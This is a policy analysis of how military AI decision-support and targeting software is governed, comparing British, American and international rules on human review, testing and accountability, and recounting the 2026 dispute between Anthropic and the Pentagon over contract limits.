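The directive also has firmer requirements for human oversight than the American pathway. For every approved use, staff must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. One of the ministry's most senior officials, or occasionally ministers, must approve the projects with the highest ethical risk. Each major defence organisation must submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, supported by evidence that auditors can examine.

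Some of the directive's provisions are weaker. An expert "should", but need not, make additional checks on outputs that support important or risky decisions. The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of test cases. Where AI replaces human judgement, the directive lets staff argue that the risk is no greater than before. That argument is reasonable only if someone has measured how often the humans were wrong. Staff may also depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

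The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the tools for carrying it out are unfinished. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where the directive is hard to apply, including how to manage evidence and how people interact with the software, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) adds that faster procurement does not by itself address how AI differs from other purchases. A directive that requires monitoring is of little use if the contract does not give the ministry access to the model and its data.

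### Cleared reviewers for secret systems

Armed forces have good reason to keep some test results secret. If an enemy learned that a detector misses launchers under a particular kind of netting, it would use that netting to hide them. But secrecy also protects a bad system from criticism, and the staff who depend on it may be the last to learn of its faults. Suppliers can also withhold information. CETaS (2024), a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warns that buying AI from industry for national security can bring opaque supply chains and too little security testing.

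Reviewers with security clearance can examine such systems without publishing their weaknesses. The American test office is one model, though it belongs to the department whose weapons it judges. It has relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body outside the Pentagon. After the 2025 cuts, the Pentagon ended all the institute's work for the office, CBS News reported. The institute's contractors managed the store of test data, so the stoppage disrupted access to it for about two months. GAO asks whether the Pentagon should have its own repository and whether the test office needs more secure workspace for classified reviews.

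GAO is better protected because it answers to Congress, but in this case it examined staffing and procedures, not the accuracy of any model. Britain has an ethics panel that includes outside experts and had met ten times by the time the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) describe briefings from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were applying JSP 936. Such a panel can ask awkward questions, but its role is advisory and it depends on what officials choose to show it. The public can check even less, since a resource page for *JSP 936* lists the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, as unavailable to them.

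A stronger arrangement would let reviewers with security clearances choose their own sample from the logs and report to someone who can suspend the system. They could also keep test cases that the developer never sees and run each new version on them inside a secure facility. Their funding should not depend on the office that runs the system.

Delay also has drawbacks, because staff keep using a worse version while a better one awaits approval. While reviewers collect verified cases, they could let a new system direct cameras or suggest files for analysts to read, and postpone its use for nominating targets until they have enough cases. They could then publish a broad result, such as "between 1% and 5% of flags wrong, tested this year", which would give an enemy very little help in evading the system.

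## Which rules govern use and human approval?

Armed forces have detailed rules for weapons that select their own targets, but few for software that recommends targets to people. The law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, applies to both, but it doesn't specify what a reviewer's screen must show or how long a review must take. In 2026 the US Congress considered several ways to fill part of this gap. Governments have also made international political commitments on military AI, but these aren't legally binding.

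### Rules written for weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A targeting platform does not fit easily into those talks because it isn't a weapon. Civilian law doesn't cover these platforms either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

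Suppose a force buys two systems. One is a drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks any it finds. The other is software that rates how likely each of the valley's 10,000 residents is to be a fighter and sends the highest-rated names to an officer for approval. Rules that cover only autonomous weapons would require special approval for the drone but not for the software, although the software could lead to many more deaths.

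One way to judge a rule on human approval is by whether it specifies what the reviewer must see and do. Suppose an officer opens a file that reads "launcher, 0.85". A rule that requires "appropriate judgement" lets the officer approve it at once. A more specific rule might require the officer to look at a recent image from another sensor and write down what it shows. An inspector could later check whether the officer had opened that image, but would struggle to check whether the officer's judgement had been "appropriate".

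### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

A weapon can meet the requirement without a person approving every target. A ship's defensive gun facing a dozen incoming missiles may have to fire before a sailor could approve each shot, so people exercise their judgement in deciding when to switch it on. That flexibility makes the phrase hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

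Other parts of the directive are more concrete and require developers to test these weapons under realistic conditions. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, provided the operator chooses which to attack. It therefore covers decision-support software that is part of a weapon. It does not clearly apply to the Maven Smart System, which passes approved targets to separate weapons. Even if it did, systems that leave the choice of target to a person are generally exempt from the senior review.

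The directive was still the Pentagon's policy in July 2026, when Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) contrasted it with a bill that would put human oversight into federal law. A defence secretary can change a directive without new legislation. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes one critic's warning that such directives "can be reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without the approval of Congress. Congress had already begun to legislate in the fiscal 2026 defence act, which is now law. The act includes a framework for assessing AI models and what the Institute for Law & AI calls an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy".

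### The 2026 strategy and the older safeguards

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems. It set a goal of giving staff new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also directed officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law allows.

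Contract terms of this kind were soon central to the dispute that led the Pentagon to drop Claude. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic objected in February when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Axios, Anthropic's red lines concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Even if the company had won, its limits on autonomous weapons would not have determined how an officer reviews a target that software recommends.

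The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means partly that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2026 strategy gave the phrase "responsible AI" a different emphasis, opposing ideological tuning of models and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Directive 3000.09 still refers to the 2020 principles, but staff must now apply them alongside orders to adopt AI faster. According to Small Wars Journal, a memorandum from President Trump also calls for "rigorous oversight" as the government deploys AI.

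Since 2021 the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme has developed procedures to help commanders understand where civilians are, reduce the danger to them and learn from strikes that hurt them. Just Security reports that the programme's resources have fallen drastically since early 2025, although its legal and policy framework remains on paper. When specialists leave, an officer who doubts a target may struggle to find someone who knows, for example, that families have moved into a nearby warehouse.

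### What the Senate committee proposed

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee then drafted the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. It took most of the draft's wording on military AI from the bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and a good deal from one by Mark Kelly. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to nine, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

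The draft covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. According to the Arms Control Association and Just Security, its main requirements are:

- **Supervision and intervention.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and must receive adequate monitoring data.
- **Records.** Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
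- **Testing.** Systems must work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt.
- **Incidents.** The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Training.** Staff must learn to question, override or disengage AI outputs.

The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI.

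These requirements suit weapons better than decision support. The draft defines its central idea, "ultimate human responsibility", partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". An operator can do this with a drone that is about to attack. But software that puts a man's name on a list does not use force itself. A person does, perhaps days later and in another building. An officer can intervene by cancelling the strike at any moment, but may have no reason to if the file contains only a name and a score.

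The requirement for records would help investigators more than reviewers, who have to make their decisions before any investigation. It is also unclear what recording a neural network's "logic" would involve, since storing its weights would not explain a particular score.

The incident repository could be valuable if staff interpret "near miss" broadly. For example, if a reviewer rejects a supposed launcher after noticing that it is a crane, a report could show engineers that the detector confuses the two. But a reviewer who approves the crane as a target in five seconds may not file a report, because the software did not malfunction. Just Security found that most of the Senate bills concentrate on technical failures and few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on a machine.

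The committee would assign testing to the Pentagon's independent test office, giving it more systems to examine. The office lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, the department's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds.

#### An error standard that may have disappeared

One of the competing bills, Elissa Slotkin's, had a clearer standard. It would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but would let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. One condition for a waiver was that the system's error rate be no higher than that of trained human operators. The Senate committee adopted the ban without the waiver, which makes the ban stronger but probably also removes the comparison with human error.

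Such a comparison would have been useful for decision support too. In early tests that Just Security cites, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snow, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. That version would have failed a test that required it to recognise tanks as well as people did. But a single error rate may not show the trade-off between missing tanks and misidentifying other vehicles as tanks. Suppose software misses 40 of 100 tanks but never mistakes a tractor for one, while an analyst misses 16 tanks and labels ten tractors as tanks. The software would be safer for farmers despite finding fewer tanks, so a law would have to specify which errors count.

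### What the House proposed

The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A section from Representative Sara Jacobs would order the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The section explicitly covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force.

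An earlier draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, names the kinds of software it would cover, including systems for target development, for matching weapons to targets and for recommending attacks. It would therefore apply to software that scores people long before anyone asks a commander to approve a strike. Just Security criticises the proposed legislation for concentrating on the final decision to use force, but the House draft at least covers these earlier stages.

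However, the House would let the defence secretary decide nearly all the content of the policy. Under the May draft, the secretary would have a year to write requirements on human involvement, auditing, testing and training. These would have to be "appropriate", "operationally responsive" or "combat-effective", but the draft sets no minimum for any of them. Operations could continue while officials wrote the policy. The secretary would also have to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses the department had approved, restricted or suspended. The reports might be the most useful part of the provision, since Congress could see whether the policy ever led the department to refuse a system or use.

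The committee's summary and the draft also differ on what happens after engineers change a system. The summary mentions "rapid revalidation", which suggests fresh checks. The draft requires procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after changes to software, models or data, which suggests getting the new version to troops quickly. One procedure could do both, but a hurried office might do only what the draft requires.

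#### Verifying a target without AI

A separate bipartisan bill comes closer to specifying what a reviewer must do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would apply to any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The Pentagon would have to identify the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a secondary source. Axios reports that this source must not be AI and missile defence systems would be exempt.

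An inspector could easily check whether an officer had followed this rule. But the rule would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab. If software had nominated the school, an officer could have complied by "verifying" the target against the outdated record, which people had entered and reviewed without AI. The source used for verification needs to be recent and independent of the evidence behind the nomination, as well as free of AI.

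A ban on AI in the check could also exclude good evidence, such as an automatic comparison of the target list with public maps. A better rule would let staff use such software to find reasons to reject a target, but not to confirm one.

### Where the bill stands

In mid-July, Just Security expected the Senate to pass its version of the defence bill within days, but on 23 July the Senate withdrew the motion to begin considering it, according to BillTrack50's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the bill. The next month, *Questions for Congress* by Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

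The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It is a new bill that provides for a joint explanatory statement, the form Congress has often used for a compromise between the two chambers. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it before it becomes law.

The December text includes some of the House's ideas on testing, including a central list of test laboratories and ranges. This list is separate from the Senate's repository of AI incidents. It is not yet confirmed whether the compromise keeps that repository, the rules on supervision and target records, or the House's extension to decision support. All of these provisions are still proposals.

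### International commitments

The United Nations has begun to treat decision support separately from autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC prepared its 2025 submission on military AI for this consultation.

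A follow-up resolution in 2025 led to informal exchanges among states in June 2026. General Assembly resolutions of this kind and informal exchanges do not bind states, though both can contribute to later rules. Neither resolution sets out how a reviewer should examine a target.

Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced more detailed commitments, but with less support from the largest powers each time. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action in 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

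The Seoul blueprint covers military AI in general, so it includes decision support. It calls for appropriate human involvement and says the relevant staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. This describes what a reviewer needs more closely than most of the American proposals do. But the blueprint is not legally binding, and it does not specify how much explanation is enough. A heatmap over a vehicle or a list of the phone calls behind a man's score might count as an explanation even if it does not help an officer find a mistake.

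The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is unusual in naming automation bias. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce that bias.

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI in general, so they cover NATO's version of Maven. Allies have accepted them as policy, but an officer in a NATO headquarters would need local instructions to know what to check.

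#### The Trump–Xi statement

The newest commitment is also the least detailed. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen, that President Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

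Bessent's wording does not make clear what the agreement covers. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as referring to "any military decisions" that "SI" makes, apparently short for superintelligence. Read literally, this concerns decisions a machine makes by itself. The two presidents may therefore have promised nothing new about decision support, where a person already makes the decision. On a broader reading, people must be involved wherever AI contributes to a decision, but an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds would meet that requirement.

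Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. A spoken account of a meeting doesn't bind either country as a treaty would. But the statement is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which concerned only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement could become useful if officials from both sides agree on definitions.

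### What must a reviewer see and do?

The table compares these rules, along with the British directive JSP 936, which already applies to decision support.

| Rule | Legal force | Covers decision support? | Reviewer must see | Reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds US forces as policy | Only as part of a weapon | Clear controls and system status | Exercise "appropriate" judgement |
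| Senate committee draft | Proposal | Yes, if used in targeting | "Adequate" monitoring data | Learn to question outputs; be able to stop the system |
| House provision | Proposal | Yes, explicitly | Defence secretary to decide | Defence secretary to decide |
| Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act | Proposal | Probably | A secondary source that is not AI | Verify the target against it |
| JSP 936 | Binds British defence staff as policy | Yes | No fixed list | Follow the plan for each use; extra expert checks are advisable |
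| UN resolution 79/239 | Not binding | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Seoul blueprint | Not binding | Yes | Outputs that staff can understand and trace | Remain appropriately involved |
| NATO principles | Policy commitment | Yes | Explainable, traceable outputs | Use appropriate judgement and care |
| Trump–Xi statement | No treaty | Unclear | Not specified | Be "involved" |

None of these rules requires the reviewer to see a measured error rate, the age of the data or an unresolved alert. Only the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act requires every target to be checked against other evidence. More governments have endorsed the vaguer commitments, perhaps because they can support "appropriate" involvement without changing how their staff work.

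Armed forces may have stricter secret rules, such as rules of engagement that require two sources for certain targets. These could protect civilians better than any rule in the table. But outsiders cannot tell whether such rules exist for a particular system, or whether commanders waived them during busy periods.

A specific public rule need not reveal anything useful to an enemy, who might learn only that American officers check recent images. For a planned strike on a building, the rule might require the screen to show the date of the newest image, the software's error rate in testing and any unresolved alerts. The reviewer would then have to check one recent source that the software had not used, and could refuse to approve the strike without a superior's permission.

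### Would more checks cost lives?

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. Critics at the hearing also argued that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets.

In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. A large staff working in parallel could still have spent much longer on each target, so the pace doesn't show how carefully each person worked.

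Pentagon leaders emphasise the danger of being slower than an enemy. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. The strongest case against extra checks is that delay can also kill people, because a launcher that drives away during a review may later fire on a city.

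Suppose software flags 100 vehicles, of which 90 are launchers and ten are farm lorries carrying two people each. A 15-minute check identifies nine of the lorries and spares 18 people, but 18 of the launchers drive away in that time. The check saves lives overall if those launchers go on to kill nine people, an average of one for every two launchers, but not if they kill 36, an average of two each. The result also depends on whether a drone can follow the vehicles while the reviewer works.

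The argument is much weaker for fixed targets. A headquarters or an ammunition store, or a school mistaken for one, will usually still be there in an hour. If a second-source check took half an hour, checking 2,000 such targets would take 1,000 hours, which 25 analysts on ten-hour shifts could finish in four days. That is a real burden during a campaign, but a small one for a force that can use 2,000 munitions in that time. Staff could also do much of the checking before the war begins.

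A rule could therefore set minimum checks according to urgency, as the missile defence exemption in the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act already roughly does. An officer might need only a live image and a no-strike check for an enemy launcher preparing to fire, but would have to complete the full check for a planned strike on a building. Commanders under pressure might then call too many targets urgent, so the rule should also require staff to record when they first identified each target. An inspector could then tell that someone had avoided the full check if, for example, a building labelled urgent had been on the target list for three years.

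## Who answers when a machine-supported strike is wrong?

When a mistaken strike breaks the law of armed conflict, the state whose forces carried it out is responsible, whether the error came from an officer or a program. But few courts can hear a claim against it. Individuals seldom face punishment for honest mistakes, and the companies that supply the software have strong legal defences.

In an invented case, a platform scores a city's residents from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. A taxi driver scores 83 because he uses a phone that once belonged to a cousin in the group. Aircraft bomb his house at night, killing him, his wife and their two children.

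| Who | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Trained the model on files that list some rescue workers as fighters | Some labels were unreliable |
| Supplier | Sold and maintains the platform | Nobody had tested it in this city, as it told the force |
| Targeting chief | Lowered the threshold from 90 to 80 to get more targets | 10% of people scoring above 90 were wrongly flagged; nobody had checked those between 80 and 90 |
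| Analyst | Nominated the driver after two minutes | His score and phone records |
| Commander | Approved the strike | "Fighter, confirmed", from a list with a 10% error rate |

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Under a 1907 Hague Convention and Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks their rules must pay compensation "if the case demands", and nobody has to prove that a particular officer was guilty. If the staff could feasibly have checked who used the phone and did not, the state has breached its duty to verify targets. The state may owe nothing if they took every feasible precaution and still got the target wrong.

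The driver's relatives would struggle to find a court. States are generally immune from suits in other countries' courts, and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States in that court after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and based its case on aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty. The two states settled in 1996, with the United States paying $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, about $249,000 each, without admitting liability. The United States has since left the friendship treaty, and the aviation treaties do not cover a missile strike on a school like the one in Minab, so Iran has no obvious way to bring that case to the court.

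Courts in the attacker's own country are occasionally more open. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing an Afghan farmhouse in 2007, because the state could not show what had made the house a military target. That was only a first-instance ruling, but it shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the force in the invented case kept no log of its decision, the family would win in a court that puts the burden on the state, but would probably lose if they had to prove the case themselves.

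### War crimes and honest mistakes

A prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind to convict the analyst or the commander of a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. The commander believed the man he targeted was a fighter, and a genuine mistake of that kind can be a defence even if it was careless.

Some courts have accepted less than intent. In the Galić case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough but negligence could not. An attacker is reckless if he knows there is a serious risk that the people he is attacking are civilians and goes ahead anyway. The log would record the same two-minute check whether the analyst was negligent or reckless. She was negligent if she never wondered who used the phone. She may have been reckless if she knew that phones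 in the city often change hands, suspected that this one had, and nominated the driver regardless.

The International Criminal Court can usually try only attacks on the territory of its member states or by their nationals, and neither Iran nor the United States is a member. When the court lacks jurisdiction, prosecution depends mostly on the attacker's own authorities.

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order, if they knew or had reason to know that their subordinates were committing or about to commit them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is called command responsibility. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the prosecutor must first find a person who did. If the analyst was only negligent, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The case against the commander would be stronger if analysts had nominated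 people they believed to be civilians, and the commander had read a report about it and let them continue.

### Does a known error rate change the commander's position?

A documented error rate of 10% does not prove a crime, because the law lets attackers act despite some doubt. But a commander who accepted that rate cannot later claim to have been unaware of the risk.

The difficulty grows with the number of strikes. If each person on the list has a 90% chance of being a fighter and the errors are independent, the probability that 50 approved targets are all fighters is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The commander can be almost certain that at least one is a civilian, without knowing which. The ICC's definition of intent includes consequences that a person knows will occur "in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor might apply this to the whole series of strikes. The defence would answer that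 each attack must be judged separately, and that the commander thought each target was probably a fighter. No international court has ruled on this question for a machine-generated list.

The targeting chief may be in more legal danger than the commander, although he never saw the driver's name. Suppose 800 people score above 90, and 80 of them (10%) are wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 200 people, of whom 80 are wrongly flagged. The error rate rises to 16% for the whole list, but it is 40% for the people added. The commander still sees the 10% figure and may have acted reasonably on it. The targeting chief knew that the figure did not cover the new names and could have had staff check 50 of them first.

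An error rate can also help a commander. If recent tests had found that 1% of flags were wrong, and staff had then confirmed the driver's identity from a separate source, the records would be good evidence of care. But a commander who expects a bad result may have an incentive not to measure, which inquiries could remove by treating the failure to measure as a failure to take precautions. Wolf's reading of the duty to verify would support this, because it begins with measuring how many people a system wrongly flags.

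### Discipline within the service

Armed forces can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. In the United States, negligent dereliction of duty is an offence under military law, and commanders can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial. But these penalties depend on the service's own inquiry. After an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its personnel and prosecuted none. Its investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because the crew did not know the building was a hospital. The military punished nobody for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

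An inquiry into the hypothetical strike might easily blame the wrong person. A timestamp proves that the analyst broke a clear rule about checking identity, but the targeting chief may have broken no rule if none governed the threshold. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the blame for a system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it.

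### Developers and suppliers

A developer who helps someone commit a war crime can also be guilty, but a prosecutor would have to show at least that the developer knew about the crime. If the strike was an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for the developer to assist.

The family could instead sue the supplier for damages. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects a military contractor from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor passed on the dangers it knew about. The supplier's warning that nobody had tested the model in this city would help its defence. But *Boyle* concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, which officials could examine on a drawing. With a trained model, officials may approve a required accuracy but not the particular weights that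 produced a score of 83, so it is less clear that the defence would apply.

Suppliers may also share the government's protection from claims about combat. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and the makers of the Vincennes's combat system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially when a contractor has not followed its instructions. Even a family that overcame these defences would need the model, the test results and the logs to prove a fault, and the government can ask the court to exclude them as state secrets.

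### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument is that people can fairly be blamed only for things they could foresee or control. Developers cannot foresee which cases a trained model will get wrong, and the officers who use it do not control what it has learned. Blaming or punishing the machine would be pointless. So nobody may be at fault for a death that would have been somebody's fault if a person had made the decision.

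The problem can remain with decision support, because the person who approves each strike may have too little information to deserve much of the blame. The commander who reads "fighter, confirmed" has the authority to refuse but has seen no reason to. Dorsey and Bo warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort accountability as well as oversight.

The usual reply is that people are responsible because they chose the system, set its threshold, decided how long a check should take and trusted the result. They only had to foresee that the software would flag some people who use second-hand phones, not that it would flag this taxi driver. In the same way, a hospital that buys an untested scanner is responsible for the tumours the scanner misses, even though nobody could have predicted which patients would have them.

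This convincingly answers the moral argument, but it leaves a legal problem. Each person in the chain may have been only slightly careless, and a criminal court cannot combine several people's carelessness into one person's intent. The problem also exists without machine learning. In the Minab case, Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported in March that investigators were examining how the wrong information had passed from the Defense Intelligence Agency to Central Command, and whether the agency that studies satellite images had played a part. Software lengthens such chains by adding engineers, suppliers and whoever sets the threshold.

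The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons, without requiring proof that anyone intended the violations. A similar rule for decision-support systems would spare the driver's relatives having to find out whose mistake killed him. The rule would do less to change behaviour if compensation came from a central budget and the targeting staff never noticed the cost.

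### Can suppliers act as a check?

A supplier can also try to prevent harm by refusing to let armed forces use its product in certain ways. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested how much power this gives a company.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept.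 Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a supplier is a risk if it might, even for good reasons, alter a product so that it no longer does what the department needs. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage,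 not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

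A refusal by one supplier has little effect when others offer similar products, and the Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the work in Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Palantir's technology chief said in October that the change had had no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. These comparisons don't measure how often each model is wrong.

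Anthropic's restrictions did not cover strikes that an officer approves, like the one on the taxi driver. The California court found that the restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used its model. A supplier that asks questions after a strike may also lose the Pentagon's trust. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic partly because an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

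#### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), permits use "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or policy requires human control. It also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for people. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, involves staff with security clearances, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify that the government respects OpenAI's limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected the safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, since Hegseth had refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

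OpenAI's technical controls should let it see more than Anthropic could, but they check whether a use is permitted, not whether a target is correct. If a model ranked the taxi driver ninth on a list and an officer approved him after two minutes, the contract would probably permit that use.

Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" (*Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story carried by Hiru News). By the end of 1 May, the Pentagon had cleared eight firms for its classified networks, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). In July, Senator Warren's office complained that the department had released no meaningful information about safeguards in these contracts (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

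#### Should companies set military policy?

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His objection to a supplier veto is serious. Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, but they can't remove a company's board. The board may also know little about an operation, and may change its policy when the company's leadership changes. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

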